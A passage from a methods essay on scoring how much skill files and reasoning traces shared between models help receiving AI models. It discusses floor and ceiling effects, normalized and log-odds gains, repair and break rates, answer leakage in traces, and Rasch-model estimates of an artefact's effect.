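Loose gains were similar for all eight models, between 5.1 and 7.4 points, and had a correlation of 0.45 with the loose baseline. Strict gains ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 points and rose steeply with the baseline, with a correlation of 0.95 with the loose baseline and 0.97 with the strict one. Mathematical coupling can't explain these high correlations, because it pushes the correlation between baseline and gain downwards.

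*SkillForgeBench* concludes that skill files mainly help strong models, because following guidance takes knowledge that weak models lack. The loose scores give that explanation little support. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest loose baseline and Opus 4.8 the highest, yet the files helped them meet almost the same number of extra requirements.

### How all-or-nothing scoring hides a gain

Suppose that a task has k requirements and that a model meets each one with probability q, independently of the others. Its expected loose score is q, and its chance of a strict pass is

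P(strict pass) = q^k

Now let a skill file raise q by six points for three models, on tasks with eight requirements.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Strict pass rate | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 56% | 0.4% → 1.0% | 0.6 points | 0.006 | 0.91 |
| 70% → 76% | 5.8% → 11.1% | 5.4 points | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| 90% → 96% | 43.0% → 72.1% | 29.1 points | 0.51 | 1.23 |

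The file helped all three models equally, but the strict gain is about fifty times as large for the strongest model as for the weakest. With k requirements, a small rise in q raises the strict pass rate by about kq^(k−1) times as much. For eight requirements, that factor is 0.06 at a q of 50% and 3.8 at 90%, so strict scoring shrinks gains for models with a q below about 74% and magnifies them for models above it.

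This is enough to produce the pattern in SkillForgeBench. A sample of 100 tasks averaged 7.7 requirements each. With k = 7.7, the loose scores predict strict gains of 12.9 points for Opus and 3.1 for Haiku, a ratio of about four to one. The actual gains were 19.2 and 5.8, about three to one. So strong models could have gained more under strict scoring even if they were no better at using the files.

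The formula gets the ratio roughly right but underestimates all four of these models' pass rates, with and without help, because the requirements aren't independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may miss several requirements at once, and some tasks are easier than others. For instance, a model might meet every requirement on half its tasks and have a 70% chance of meeting each requirement on the other half. Its average q is 85%, so the formula predicts a strict pass rate of 27%, but the true rate is 53%. If requirements were independent, long lists would also be much harder to pass than short ones. Haiku's assisted pass rate did fall, from 26.3% on lists of up to five requirements to 6.5% on lists of ten or more, but Opus's fell only from 48.4% to 40.7%.

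A similar problem affects attempts to model how success falls with the length of a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) treats a long task as a series of equal subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure. Ord later concluded that the rate of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks could make the rate appear to decline even if it were constant within every task. For the same reason, q^k is a good explanation of why strict gains differ, but a poor way to convert one kind of score into the other.

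### What the corrections do near zero

Normalized gain (g) barely changes the raw gain at the floor, because it divides by 1 − p0, which is close to 1 when the baseline p0 is low. At a baseline of 5%, the division makes the gain only about 5% larger. The increase is bigger for stronger receivers, so g widens the differences in SkillForgeBench. Opus's strict gain was 3.3 times Haiku's in points and 3.9 times in g.

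Log-odds gains did much better. They ranged only from 0.69 to 1.00 and had a correlation of just 0.15 with the strict baseline. Their standard deviation was 13% of their mean, compared with 39% for raw gain and 46% for g, and sampling error could account for most of what remained. The formula for strict scoring helps to explain this. When both pass rates are low, the log-odds gain is approximately

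ln(p1/p0) = k × ln(q1/q0)

where q0 and q1 are the chances of meeting each requirement without and with the file. The result depends on the proportional rise in q, and it doesn't vanish just because q^k is tiny.

This is strong evidence for log-odds because it comes from low baselines, where the two corrections disagree most. But the result doesn't hold for the loose scores of the same attempts. There, log-odds gains range from 0.24 to 0.46 and g from 0.15 to 0.31, and both rise with the baseline, while raw gain is the most even of the three. Which usefulness score looks comparable can therefore depend on how the benchmark marks an attempt.

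Log-odds gains are also unstable when there are few passes. Even Haiku passed about 57 tasks without help, but in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B in Codex went from 6 passes to 18 out of 261 attempts. The table holds the 18 fixed and varies the 6. The last column adds half a pass and half a failure to each count.

| Baseline passes | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain | Corrected log-odds gain |
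|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 points | 0.069 | infinite | 3.68 |
| 3 | 5.7 points | 0.058 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| 6 (actual) | 4.6 points | 0.047 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 3.4 points | 0.036 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Three passes either way move the log-odds gain from 0.73 to 1.85. The usual formula for its variance, given in *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis*, is

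variance = 1/[n0p0(1 − p0)] + 1/[n1p1(1 − p1)]

where n0 and n1 are the numbers of attempts without and with help. Each term grows rapidly as its pass rate approaches zero. For Qwen, the standard error is 0.48, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.1 logits.

Changing the judge can have the same effect. *SkillForgeBench* had a second model, Sonnet 5.5, re-mark some of the attempts. On 50 tasks, the original judge had passed Gemini 3.6 Flash on 8 without the skill files and 10 with them. Sonnet 5.5 passed it on 1 without them and 4 with them. The raw gain rose from 4 percentage points to 6 and g from 0.05 to 0.06, but the log-odds gain rose from 0.27 to 1.45.

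The half-pass correction is standard for small counts, and *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* credits it to Gart and colleagues, who published it in 1985. The correction removes the main bias in the estimate but can't supply the missing information, so with no passes at all, much of the estimated gain comes from the correction itself. Adding a whole pass and a whole failure instead would lower the gain in the top row from 3.68 to 3.02, but would lower Qwen's actual gain only from 1.09 to 1.05.

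The correction also assumes that attempts are independent. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* shows that some bias remains when attempts are correlated and the two pass rates differ. Qwen made three attempts at each of 87 tasks, for a total of 261. If all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 0.83 instead of 0.48.

### When the receiver can't use the help

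A scoring floor hides a real gain. Haiku's result is at least partly a floor effect, since its loose score rose. Other receivers gain little or nothing from the help because they can't carry out the instructions or can't finish an attempt at all.

In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, skill files widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Pass-or-fail marking might explain part of this, so the records of what the agents did are better evidence. In an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the files and ran out of time in all three with them. The task allowed any method, but the files favoured integer programming, an exact technique that can be slow. In one attempt with the files, DeepSeek set up the problem wrongly, corrected it and then kept debugging the search until time ran out. One of its successful attempts without them used a simpler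 approximate method.

GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same files in the same harness. In one attempt its solver was also cut off, but it switched to an approximate method and finished. The files therefore hurt a model that could already do the task without them, and no adjustment for starting level should turn that loss into a gain.

Cheng and colleagues also report that 32 of the 87 tasks showed a gain in at least one of the nine configurations and a loss in another. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if every configuration passed a task half the time, with or without the files, three attempts per condition would produce both a gain and a loss about 95% of the time. The exam case is stronger evidence because the records show how the files caused the trouble.

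*FinSkillBench* has clearer failures, even though most of its tasks give partial credit. Its agents get 12 turns to solve an investment problem and submit an answer in a fixed format. Phi-4 used up its turns on almost every attempt and averaged 0.000 in every condition. Grok-4 often produced malformed answers, and its average fell from 0.104 to 0.077 with the skill files. These results are almost no evidence about the quality of the files. Most of FinSkillBench's averages leave out Phi-4, which is reasonable as long as readers know that the average gain of 0.162 covers only models able to complete the test. Including Phi-4 would lower it to 0.144.

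A very small gain doesn't prove that a model is too weak to use the help. With help, GLM-5.1's score rose only from 0.274 to 0.285 in FinSkillBench's own harness, but from 0.397 to 0.779 in the Hermes Agent harness. Hermes gave the agent its financial tools as ready-made functions, whereas the original harness made it run scripts from the skill folder. GLM-5.1 could evidently benefit from the material once it was easier to use. The two experiments used different samples of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An item response model could test whether the ability to use help is a separate trait from solo ability.

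A low baseline doesn't prove a floor effect, because a floor hides gains only when the assisted score also stays near the bottom. On FinSkillBench's risk-identification tasks, the skill files raised the average score from 0.023 without help to 0.332.

### Partial credit

Partial credit is the most direct remedy for a scoring floor. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research tasks, agents that failed a task still passed 52% to 66% of its individual checks on average. Every agent scored 21.7 to 35.9 points higher on the checks than on whole tasks, and the difference was largest for weaker models. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved 18.5% of the tasks.

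Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the researcher's choice of metric. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that continuous metrics smooth out some of these jumps but not others. So only some of the receivers that score zero are making progress that the metric doesn't show.

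Partial credit measures how much of the work is right rather than whether it is usable. If a company can't file a report until all eight figures are correct, going from four correct figures to six may be worth nothing to it. Partial scores can also be a poor guide to full success. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling test, a measure of how close an answer came to the right word correlated poorly with getting the word right. Partial credit can also replace a floor effect with a ceiling effect. Opus starts at 79.8% on SkillForgeBench's loose scale, about where SkillAudit's strongest agents began.

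Some scoring rules fall in between. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes a score that credits a milestone only if every step within it is correct. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, keeps pass-or-fail scoring but fails a model only for missing one of the most important criteria. In the formula, this reduces k. With three requirements instead of eight, the same six-point rise in q adds 5.1 points for the weakest model in the earlier example and 15.6 for the strongest, so the ratio of their gains falls from about fifty to three.

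### Easier items and more attempts

Easier items can lift weak receivers off the floor without changing the marking, but the score then measures the artefact's value on easier work, which may be quite different. In *FinSkillBench*, agents without help averaged 0.681 on a task that mostly involved looking up figures in company filings. The skill files added nothing there because the agents already had a tool for finding the figures. On portfolio optimization, the files raised the average score from 0.247 to 0.719. An evaluator who used only the easier task would have concluded that the files were useless. Easier versions of the same task, with fewer requirements or smaller inputs, would be safer, provided that the receiver still needs what is in the file.

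More attempts make the measured pass rate less noisy, but they don't change the true rate. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its attempts. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more attempts between them at each of those tasks. They solved seven of the tasks at least once, leaving 76 unsolved after 16 attempts. Even 16 failures are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 17% on any one task, so the evaluator can't call the task impossible. But only 10 of the 664 extra attempts succeeded, which suggests that most of the pass rates were far lower.

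Trying new tasks is usually more informative than repeating old ones. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated attempts in data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, every attempt at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

Evaluators can also use extra attempts to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This raises scores near the floor, but it measures how many tasks a receiver can solve at least once, not how reliably it solves them. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 17.8%, yet Gemini solved more of the tasks at least once in four tries (27.5% against 24.6%). An artefact can likewise raise this score without raising the receiver's average pass rate. Suppose a receiver always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest,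 and an artefact makes it pass every task half the time. The pass rate stays at 50%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts rises from 50% to 94%.

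## Reasoning traces passed between models: counting repairs and breakages

A receiver's pass rate can stay the same even if an artefact changes which tasks it passes. If the artefact turns ten failures into passes and ten passes into failures, raw gain, normalized gain and log-odds gain are all zero. Researchers who give one model's reasoning traces to another have good reason to count the two kinds of change separately, because a flawed trace can lead the receiver to abandon a right answer.

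### From four counts to normalized gain

Each task has one of four outcomes:

| | Passes with the artefact | Fails with the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Passes alone | kept | broken |
| Fails alone | repaired | still failing |

The repair rate, R, is the share of the receiver's unassisted failures that become passes. The break rate, B, is the share of its unassisted passes that become failures. Repaired tasks therefore make up R(1 − p0) of the whole test and broken tasks make up B·p0, so

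p1 = p0 + R(1 − p0) − B·p0

Subtracting p0 from both sides and dividing by the headroom gives

g = R − B·p0/(1 − p0)

Normalized gain is the repair rate minus the product of the break rate and the baseline odds of a correct answer. At a baseline of 50%, the two rates count equally. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so a break rate of 5% cancels a repair rate of 45%.

Suppose artefact X repairs half of any receiver's failures and breaks nothing, while artefact Y repairs 80% of failures and breaks 20% of passes.

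| Baseline | With X | g for X | With Y | g for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.50 | 80% | −1.00 |

X and Y have the same g for a receiver that starts at 60%. But in every 100 tasks, Y breaks 12 that the receiver had solved without it, which matters a lot to anyone who relied on them. Y's g also falls from 0.75 to −1.00 as the baseline rises, even though its repair and break rates stay the same. When both rates are constant, g is constant only if the break rate is zero. Pritchard and colleagues' memory model met that condition because its students never forgot anything.

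In education research, *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change* (Dellwo, 2010) had already derived the same identity and applied it to 125 students in a calculus course. Between the first and second tests, the students corrected 60% of their wrong answers and lost 14% of their right ones, for a g of 0.40. Between the second and third, they lost only 7% of their right answers, but the penalty for lost answers barely changed (0.20, then 0.22) because the odds of a right answer had doubled.

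Dellwo calls one course more effective than another only if it has both a higher repair rate and a smaller penalty. If each course does better on one of these measures, they are "not comparable". By this rule, the interactive courses in Hake's survey can't be less effective than the traditional ones, since their average g was higher, but the two kinds might not be comparable. The rule helps guard against artefacts like Y. For receivers of different strength, though, comparing the break rates themselves would be better, since the penalty depends on the baseline.

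Walstad and Wagner (2016), in *The disaggregation of value-added test scores to assess learning outcomes*, made the same four-way split for economics courses. They called the outcomes positive, retained, negative and zero learning. On a 30-question microeconomics test, the average student went from 9.39 right answers to 12.77, which looks like steady progress. But that student had repaired 7.74 answers and broken 4.35, for a repair rate of 38% and a break rate of 46%. Walstad and Wagner recommended using the number of repairs to measure learning, since the difference between two test scores mixes repairs with breakages. (In the Rasch model, the ratio of repairs to breakages also gives an estimate of the artefact effect, δ.)

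### Correct traces and sabotaged ones

*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) applied both rates to reasoning traces. Four sender models each wrote one trace per question. Seven receiver models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered the same questions alone and then with each trace. The questions came from two sets of maths word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a science test (ARC) and a common-sense test (CommonsenseQA).

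Aggarwal and colleagues measured usefulness by the repair rate, which averaged 73% on GSM8K and 64% on ARC. To measure safety, they had each sender rewrite its own trace with one fatal error, then counted how many of the receiver's right answers became wrong. The share was 49% on GSM8K and 28% on ARC.

The two rates can't go into the formula for g, because the repair rate describes correct traces and the break rate describes sabotaged ones. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how often a correct trace broke a right answer, which somebody using an honest sender would need to know. The break rates also depend on whether the sender followed the instruction to sabotage its trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces broke only 15% of right answers on GSM8K, against 77% for Phi4-Reasoning's, but DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct trace when asked for a sabotaged one.

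Dividing by the receiver's failures deals with headroom in the simple arithmetical sense, since a receiver with ten failures can reach a repair rate of 100% as easily as one with a thousand. The repair rates still varied widely between receivers:

| Receiver | GSM8K baseline | GSM8K repair rate | ARC baseline | ARC failures | ARC repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5% | 64% | 69% | 233 | 60% |
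| Llama3.2-3B | 5% | 81% | 78% | 168 | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 59% | 77% | 176 | 60% |
| Falcon3-10B | 17% | 49% | 89% | 81 | 54% |
| Gemma3-12B | 19% | 62% | 7% | 707 | 95% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 99% | 97% | 22 | 69% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 36% | 99% | 96% | 31 | 45% |

On GSM8K, the receivers' repair rates span 50 points, while the senders' averages span only six. The repair rate therefore depends much more on which model reads the trace than on which model wrote it, a weakness in a score that is supposed to describe the trace.

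### A strong receiver's failures are harder questions

Llama3.1-70B has one of the two highest repair rates on GSM8K and the lowest on ARC. Across the seven receivers, repair rate correlates with baseline at +0.71 on GSM8K and −0.86 on ARC (−0.24 without Gemma3-12B). Seven receivers is a very small sample, but a correction that removed the effect of baseline shouldn't leave large correlations in opposite directions.

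The most likely reason is that the receivers failed different questions. On ARC, Llama3.1-70B got 726 of 757 right on its own, so its repair rate is based on only 31 questions, all of which even a strong model got wrong. Some of those may be very hard, and others may be ambiguous. Gemma2-2B's 233 failures must include many easier questions. The GSM8K failures are different. Models like Llama3.1-70B usually solve most of these problems when they can write out their working, so a baseline of 36% suggests that the receivers had to answer immediately. A trace would then supply the missing working.

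Gemma3-12B scored 7% on ARC, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of its errors probably came from something other than a lack of knowledge, such as giving answers in the wrong format. Its 95% repair rate may therefore show mainly that a trace helped it answer in the right format.

A receiver's repair rate depends on the difficulty of the questions it fails. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, 30 moderate ones and 10 hard ones, and an artefact repairs 90% of failures on moderate questions and 20% on hard ones, for any receiver. A weak receiver that fails all the moderate and hard questions has 29 of its 40 failures repaired, or 73%. A strong receiver that fails only the hard questions has two of its 10 failures repaired, or 20%. The artefact is equally effective for both receivers on the hard questions, but the weak receiver has a higher repair rate because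 it also failed the moderate questions, which are easier to repair.

One control is to calculate repair rates using only the questions that every receiver gets wrong on its own. In the example, both receivers then have a repair rate of 20%. Break rates can be calculated using only the questions that every receiver gets right on its own. Aggarwal and colleagues used a similar control for senders, but not for receivers. They kept only questions that all four senders had answered correctly, so that no sender's traces covered an easier set than another's.

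Counting repairs only on questions that every receiver failed makes the test smaller and harder, as with SkillAudit's scenarios. On ARC, Phi4-14B failed only 22 questions, so the seven receivers can't have more than 22 failures in common, and each of those would change a repair rate by at least 4.5 percentage points. The set also depends on which receivers take part, because adding a stronger one removes questions for all of them. An evaluator could reduce these problems by comparing receivers in pairs, or by reporting repair rates separately for easy and hard questions, using models outside the receiver group to judge difficulty.

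Unequal numbers of failures can also distort the traces' scores. The average repair rate on ARC is 64% if each receiver counts equally, but 77% if all the failures are pooled, because half of them are Gemma3-12B's. Aggarwal and colleagues report senders' ARC scores of 54% to 70% in one place and 71% to 81% in another, about the gap these two ways of averaging would produce.

### Repairs that would have happened anyway

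A model that fails a question may pass it on the next attempt without any help. An evaluator who runs the baseline once will credit the artefact with these spontaneous repairs, and will blame it for spontaneous breakages. If nothing about the receiver has changed, the two should balance:

R0(1 − p0) = B0·p0

where R0 and B0 are the repair and break rates when the receiver simply tries again. They cancel in g, so g is right on average, but R and B are both too high.

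The inflation also depends on the receiver's strength. At one extreme, a receiver has the same chance of passing every task, and a worthless artefact's repair rate equals that chance, so it would be 20% for a receiver that passes 20% of the time and 80% for one that passes 80% of the time. At the other extreme, a receiver's result on each task never changes between runs, so there are no spontaneous repairs. Real receivers fall between these extremes, and a rerun is needed to find out where.

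The control is to rerun the receiver without help, as suggested earlier for SkillAudit's low-scoring scenarios, but on the tasks it passed as well as those it failed. Suppose a receiver passes 40 of 100 tasks in an unassisted first run. In a second unassisted run, it passes 12 of the 60 tasks it had failed and fails 12 of the 40 it had passed. With the artefact, it instead passes 30 of the 60 and fails 6 of the 40. The apparent repair rate is 50%, but 20 points of that would have happened without the artefact. The break rate is 15%, compared with 30% without help, so the artefact prevented some passes from becoming failures.

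The rerun must not give the receiver any new information. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small language models, replaced a hint with a statement that the previous answer was wrong and a request for the final answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, which suggests that trying again did little to help these models. But telling a model that its answer was wrong is still a hint, because it eliminates one option on a four-option question and reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question.

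In education, the main source of spontaneous repairs is guessing. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, showed how to correct Walstad and Wagner's four counts for it. If each question has n options and people who don't know the answer guess evenly,

share learned = n(nF + p0 − 1)/(n − 1)²

share forgotten = n(nK + p1 − 1)/(n − 1)²

where F is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, and K is the share that went from right to wrong.

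On the economics test, which had four options per question, the correction lowers the repair rate from 38% to 17% and the break rate from 46% to about 3%. Students learned the answers to about 15% of the questions and forgot 0.3%. Almost all the apparent forgetting came from lucky guesses that students didn't repeat. Normalized gain looks like a cruder score, but it was 0.16 even without the correction, which on this test was closer to the truth than either of the uncorrected rates it combines.

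Smith and Wagner also point out that raw counts of repairs aren't comparable between classes. With four options, a class that knows ten percentage points more of the material beforehand will show about 1.9 points fewer repairs, even if both classes learn the same amount. To test whether a result exceeds chance, they simulated classes that learned nothing and recorded how many repairs guessing alone produced. For a model, rerunning the baseline is better than simulating it, because a model that doesn't know an answer may repeat the same mistake instead of guessing evenly among the options.

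### Scoring a trace before it is finished

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests (LSAT). Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on, and tried to finish the problem each time. Each reasoning model's score is the receivers' accuracy averaged over the whole length of its traces.

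The best reasoners didn't write the most useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the MATH problems, but its traces scored only 35% for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces scored 60%.

Roytburg and colleagues measured what the receivers could do with no trace, but they did not subtract this baseline from the score. This doesn't distort comparisons between reasoners when the receiver and the problems are the same, but it is unclear whether the problems were the same. The paper describes them both as problems that every reasoner solved and as problems that each reasoner solved for itself. If the second description is right, QwQ-32B's traces were tested on easier problems than GPT-OSS-120B's, because QwQ-32B solved only 40% of MATH. This could explain part of QwQ-32B's high score of 53%.

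Leaving out the baseline is a serious problem when comparing receivers. On 151 of the MATH problems, the 12 reasoners' scores ranged from 49% to 75% with Phi-3-Mini as the receiver and from 62% to 85% with Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B's unassisted accuracy was 53 points higher than the two small models' average. If the small models solved about 21% of these problems alone, as they did on the whole test, Llama-3.3-70B solved about 74%. A score of 62% would then mean a gain of about 40 points for Phi-3-Mini and a loss of 12 for Llama-3.3-70B. Continuing another model's partial reasoning under a length limit may have been harder for Llama-3.3-70B than starting from scratch.

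### When the trace gives away the answer

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared receivers with the provider, the model that wrote the trace. They tested three providers and four weaker receivers on AIME (a mathematics competition with whole-number answers), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). They report every receiver's solo accuracy, but their main measure is how far the receiver remains behind the provider after reading the complete trace. This gap averaged 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic.

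Qwen3-4B, the provider, solved 70% of the AIME problems. Of the two receivers, Qwen3-0.6B solved 16% alone and Qwen3-1.7B solved 46%. If both reached 70% with the provider's trace, their raw gains would be 54 and 24 points, their normalized gains 0.64 and 0.45, and their log-odds gains 2.5 and 1.0. All three scores would be higher for Qwen3-0.6B, even though both receivers would have the same assisted accuracy.

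But receivers that copy the answer would produce the same result. Artefact Y in the earlier example brought every receiver to 80%, just as an answer sheet that is right 80% of the time would. A receiver that always copies the sheet fixes its own mistakes where the sheet is right and loses its own correct answers where the sheet is wrong, so its score doesn't depend on its ability. An evaluator would learn only how often the sheet is right.

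To measure how much receivers copied, *Reasoning that Travels* cut each trace into ten segments and revealed them one at a time. In the condition where receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first right answers on AIME came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. On ZebraLogic, 40% came before the complete solution appeared, but by the time receivers first succeeded, the trace had given an average of 83% of the solution's entries. Disclosure mattered less on MMLU-Pro, where 64% of first right answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the receivers already knew much of the material.

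The figures from Aggarwal and colleagues may contain the same effect. With a trace, Falcon3-10B gave the same answer as the sender on 97% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, so they disagreed on about 40. But its repair rate of 49% implies that it still got about 350 questions wrong that every sender had right. These two figures can't come from the same prompts. Perhaps the traces included the final answer in only one of the measurements. If so, seven receivers had repair rates from 49% to 99% without the answer, but all agreed with the sender 96% to 98% of the time when they could see it.

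The obvious remedy is to cut the trace before the answer appears, and this can change which traces look best. When Roytburg and colleagues removed every portion that contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking's MATH score fell from 60% to 43%, and its rank fell from first to sixth. OpenReasoning-32B stayed at 58% and moved from second to first. However, the cut also removes the most developed reasoning, and the program that searched for answers missed about a quarter of them in a hand-checked sample.

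Roytburg and colleagues also tested traces that ended in a wrong answer. The reasoners' rankings on right and wrong traces were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. If reasoners had scored well only because receivers copied them, the highest scorers should have done the most damage on the wrong traces. The similar rankings are therefore some evidence that the working itself helped, though the reasoners went wrong on different problems. QwQ-32B, which came first on wrong MATH traces, had failed 60% of the test, so its failures probably included many easier problems that the receivers could sometimes solve anyway.

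The best evidence that traces can help without disclosing the answer comes from the other condition in *Reasoning that Travels*, which let receivers continue the reasoning before they answered. In that condition, 88% of first successes on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. Receivers could solve some of these problems alone, so Cheng, Chen and colleagues separately examined the 494 cases where the receiver had failed without any of the trace and then succeeded before the answer appeared. In about half, the trace had mainly supplied an approach to the problem, and in most of the rest it had supplied intermediate results.

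Even these 494 must include some spontaneous repairs, because each receiver got a fresh set of attempts with every new segment and its first success counted. A receiver with a 20% chance of solving a problem unaided in each set would have a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five sets. Giving receivers the same number of fresh attempts without a trace would show how many repairs to subtract.

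## Estimating an artefact's effect apart from the receiver's ability: Rasch models of change

An evaluator can also use the counts of repairs and breakages to estimate δ, the amount an artefact adds to the log-odds of passing. The evaluator doesn't need to know the receiver's ability or the items' difficulty, because both cancel out of the calculation. Psychologists developed this method half a century ago to measure the effects of treatment and teaching. It handles ceilings better than any score calculated from average pass rates, but it relies on assumptions that AI models often violate.

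### How ability and difficulty cancel out

Suppose a receiver attempts one item twice, once alone and once with the artefact. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of passing alone are θ − β, the receiver's ability minus the item's difficulty. Call this difference a. The odds of passing are then e^a alone and e^(a+δ) with help. If the two attempts are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives

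P(fails alone, passes with help) = e^(a+δ) / [(1 + e^a)(1 + e^(a+δ))]

P(passes alone, fails with help) = e^a / [(1 + e^a)(1 + e^(a+δ))]

The denominators are the same, so dividing the first probability by the second leaves e^(a+δ)/e^a, which is e^δ. Ability and difficulty have both gone. Among items that the receiver passes in exactly one condition, the chance that the pass came with the artefact is therefore

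e^δ / (1 + e^δ)

For a worthless artefact this is one half, and for an artefact with δ = 1 it is 73%. Turning the formula round gives an estimate of δ:

δ = ln(number of fail–pass items / number of pass–fail items)

If a receiver has 60 fail–pass items and 15 pass–fail items, δ is ln(60/15), or 1.39, meaning the artefact multiplied the odds of passing by about four. The standard error is √(1/60 + 1/15), or 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.95 logits. These results are the same whether the receiver passed 20 other items or 2,000 both with and without the artefact.

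The 15 pass–fail items don't necessarily mean that the artefact did harm. Under the model, a receiver with a 60% chance of passing an item alone and an 80% chance with help will still pass alone and fail with help 12% of the time by chance. Spontaneous repairs inflate the repair rate, but they don't bias δ, because with a worthless artefact spontaneous breakages are as common as spontaneous repairs, and the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

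Medical statisticians use the same calculation for matched pairs. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) traces the idea to Penrose's 1934 work on parental age and Down's syndrome, which compared siblings within each family so that the effects of whatever they shared cancelled out. Here, the effects of the receiver and the item cancel in the same way.

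If an evaluator gives each pairing of a receiver and an item its own starting level and fits all of those levels together with δ by ordinary maximum likelihood, the estimate of δ comes out exactly twice as large as it should be, at 2.77 in the example. This happens because two attempts per pairing are too few, and adding more items doesn't help.

With several attempts per condition, the evaluator can pair every unassisted attempt at an item with every assisted attempt at the same item. A receiver that passes an item on one of three attempts alone and on all three with help contributes six fail–pass pairs (two failures times three passes) and no pass–fail pairs. The log of the ratio of total fail–pass pairs to total pass–fail pairs across items, known as the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, again gives δ. Pairs from the same item aren't independent, so the confidence interval should come from resampling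 whole items.

### What happens at the ceiling

An item that the receiver passes both with and without the artefact lowers the raw gain, because it counts as zero gain. The estimate of δ excludes such items, as well as those the receiver fails both times. For receivers near the top or bottom of the scale, the estimate is therefore right on average if the test is large enough, but much less precise. The table shows the expected results for 100 equally hard items when the true δ is 1.

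| Baseline | Fail–pass items | Pass–fail items | Standard error of δ | Items needed for a margin of ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 480 |
| 50% | 36.6 | 13.4 | 0.32 | 160 |
| 80% | 18.3 | 6.7 | 0.45 | 310 |
| 95% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 1,160 |

The ratio of the two counts is the same in every row, but a receiver that starts at 95% needs over seven times as many items as one that starts at 50%. Most AI benchmarks are far too small for that. Comparing receivers takes even more data, because both estimates contain error. If a second receiver had 20 fail–pass items and 10 pass–fail items, its δ would be 0.69, half the first receiver's 1.39. The difference has a standard error of 0.48, so it could easily be due to chance.

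Given enough items, though, δ can distinguish a test-side ceiling from a receiver-side one, which the other scores can't do. Take a receiver that passes 95% of 1,000 items alone. If the artefact adds one logit but the test has too few hard items to show it, we should see about 49 fail–pass items and 18 pass–fail items. If the receiver already knows everything in the artefact, we should see about 48 of each. The raw gains in the two cases, 3 points and zero, both look negligible.

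*Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* proposes a way to use concordant pairs, which the standard method discards. That could help at the ceiling, where almost all pairs are concordant. But without further assumptions, an item that a receiver passes both with and without the artefact contains no information about δ, so any gain in precision has to come from assumptions about the receivers' ability or the items' difficulty.

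### Why averages hide the effect

The log-odds gain calculated from average pass rates understates δ on a test of mixed difficulty, and it can miss most of the effect when some items are very easy for the receiver and the rest are very hard. Suppose half the items have difficulty −3 and half +3, and a receiver of ability 0 gets an artefact with δ = 1. The receiver's pass rate rises from 95.3% to 98.2% on the easy items and from 4.7% to 11.9% on the hard ones. Its average rises from 50% to 55%, a log-odds gain of only 0.20.

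In 1,000 such items, we should see about 80 fail–pass items and 29 pass–fail items. These counts give ln(80/29) = 1.01, which differs from the correct value of 1 only because of rounding.

Averaging can distort comparisons because it shrinks some receivers' gains more than others'. The next table shows this for three receivers that take the same test with the same artefact.

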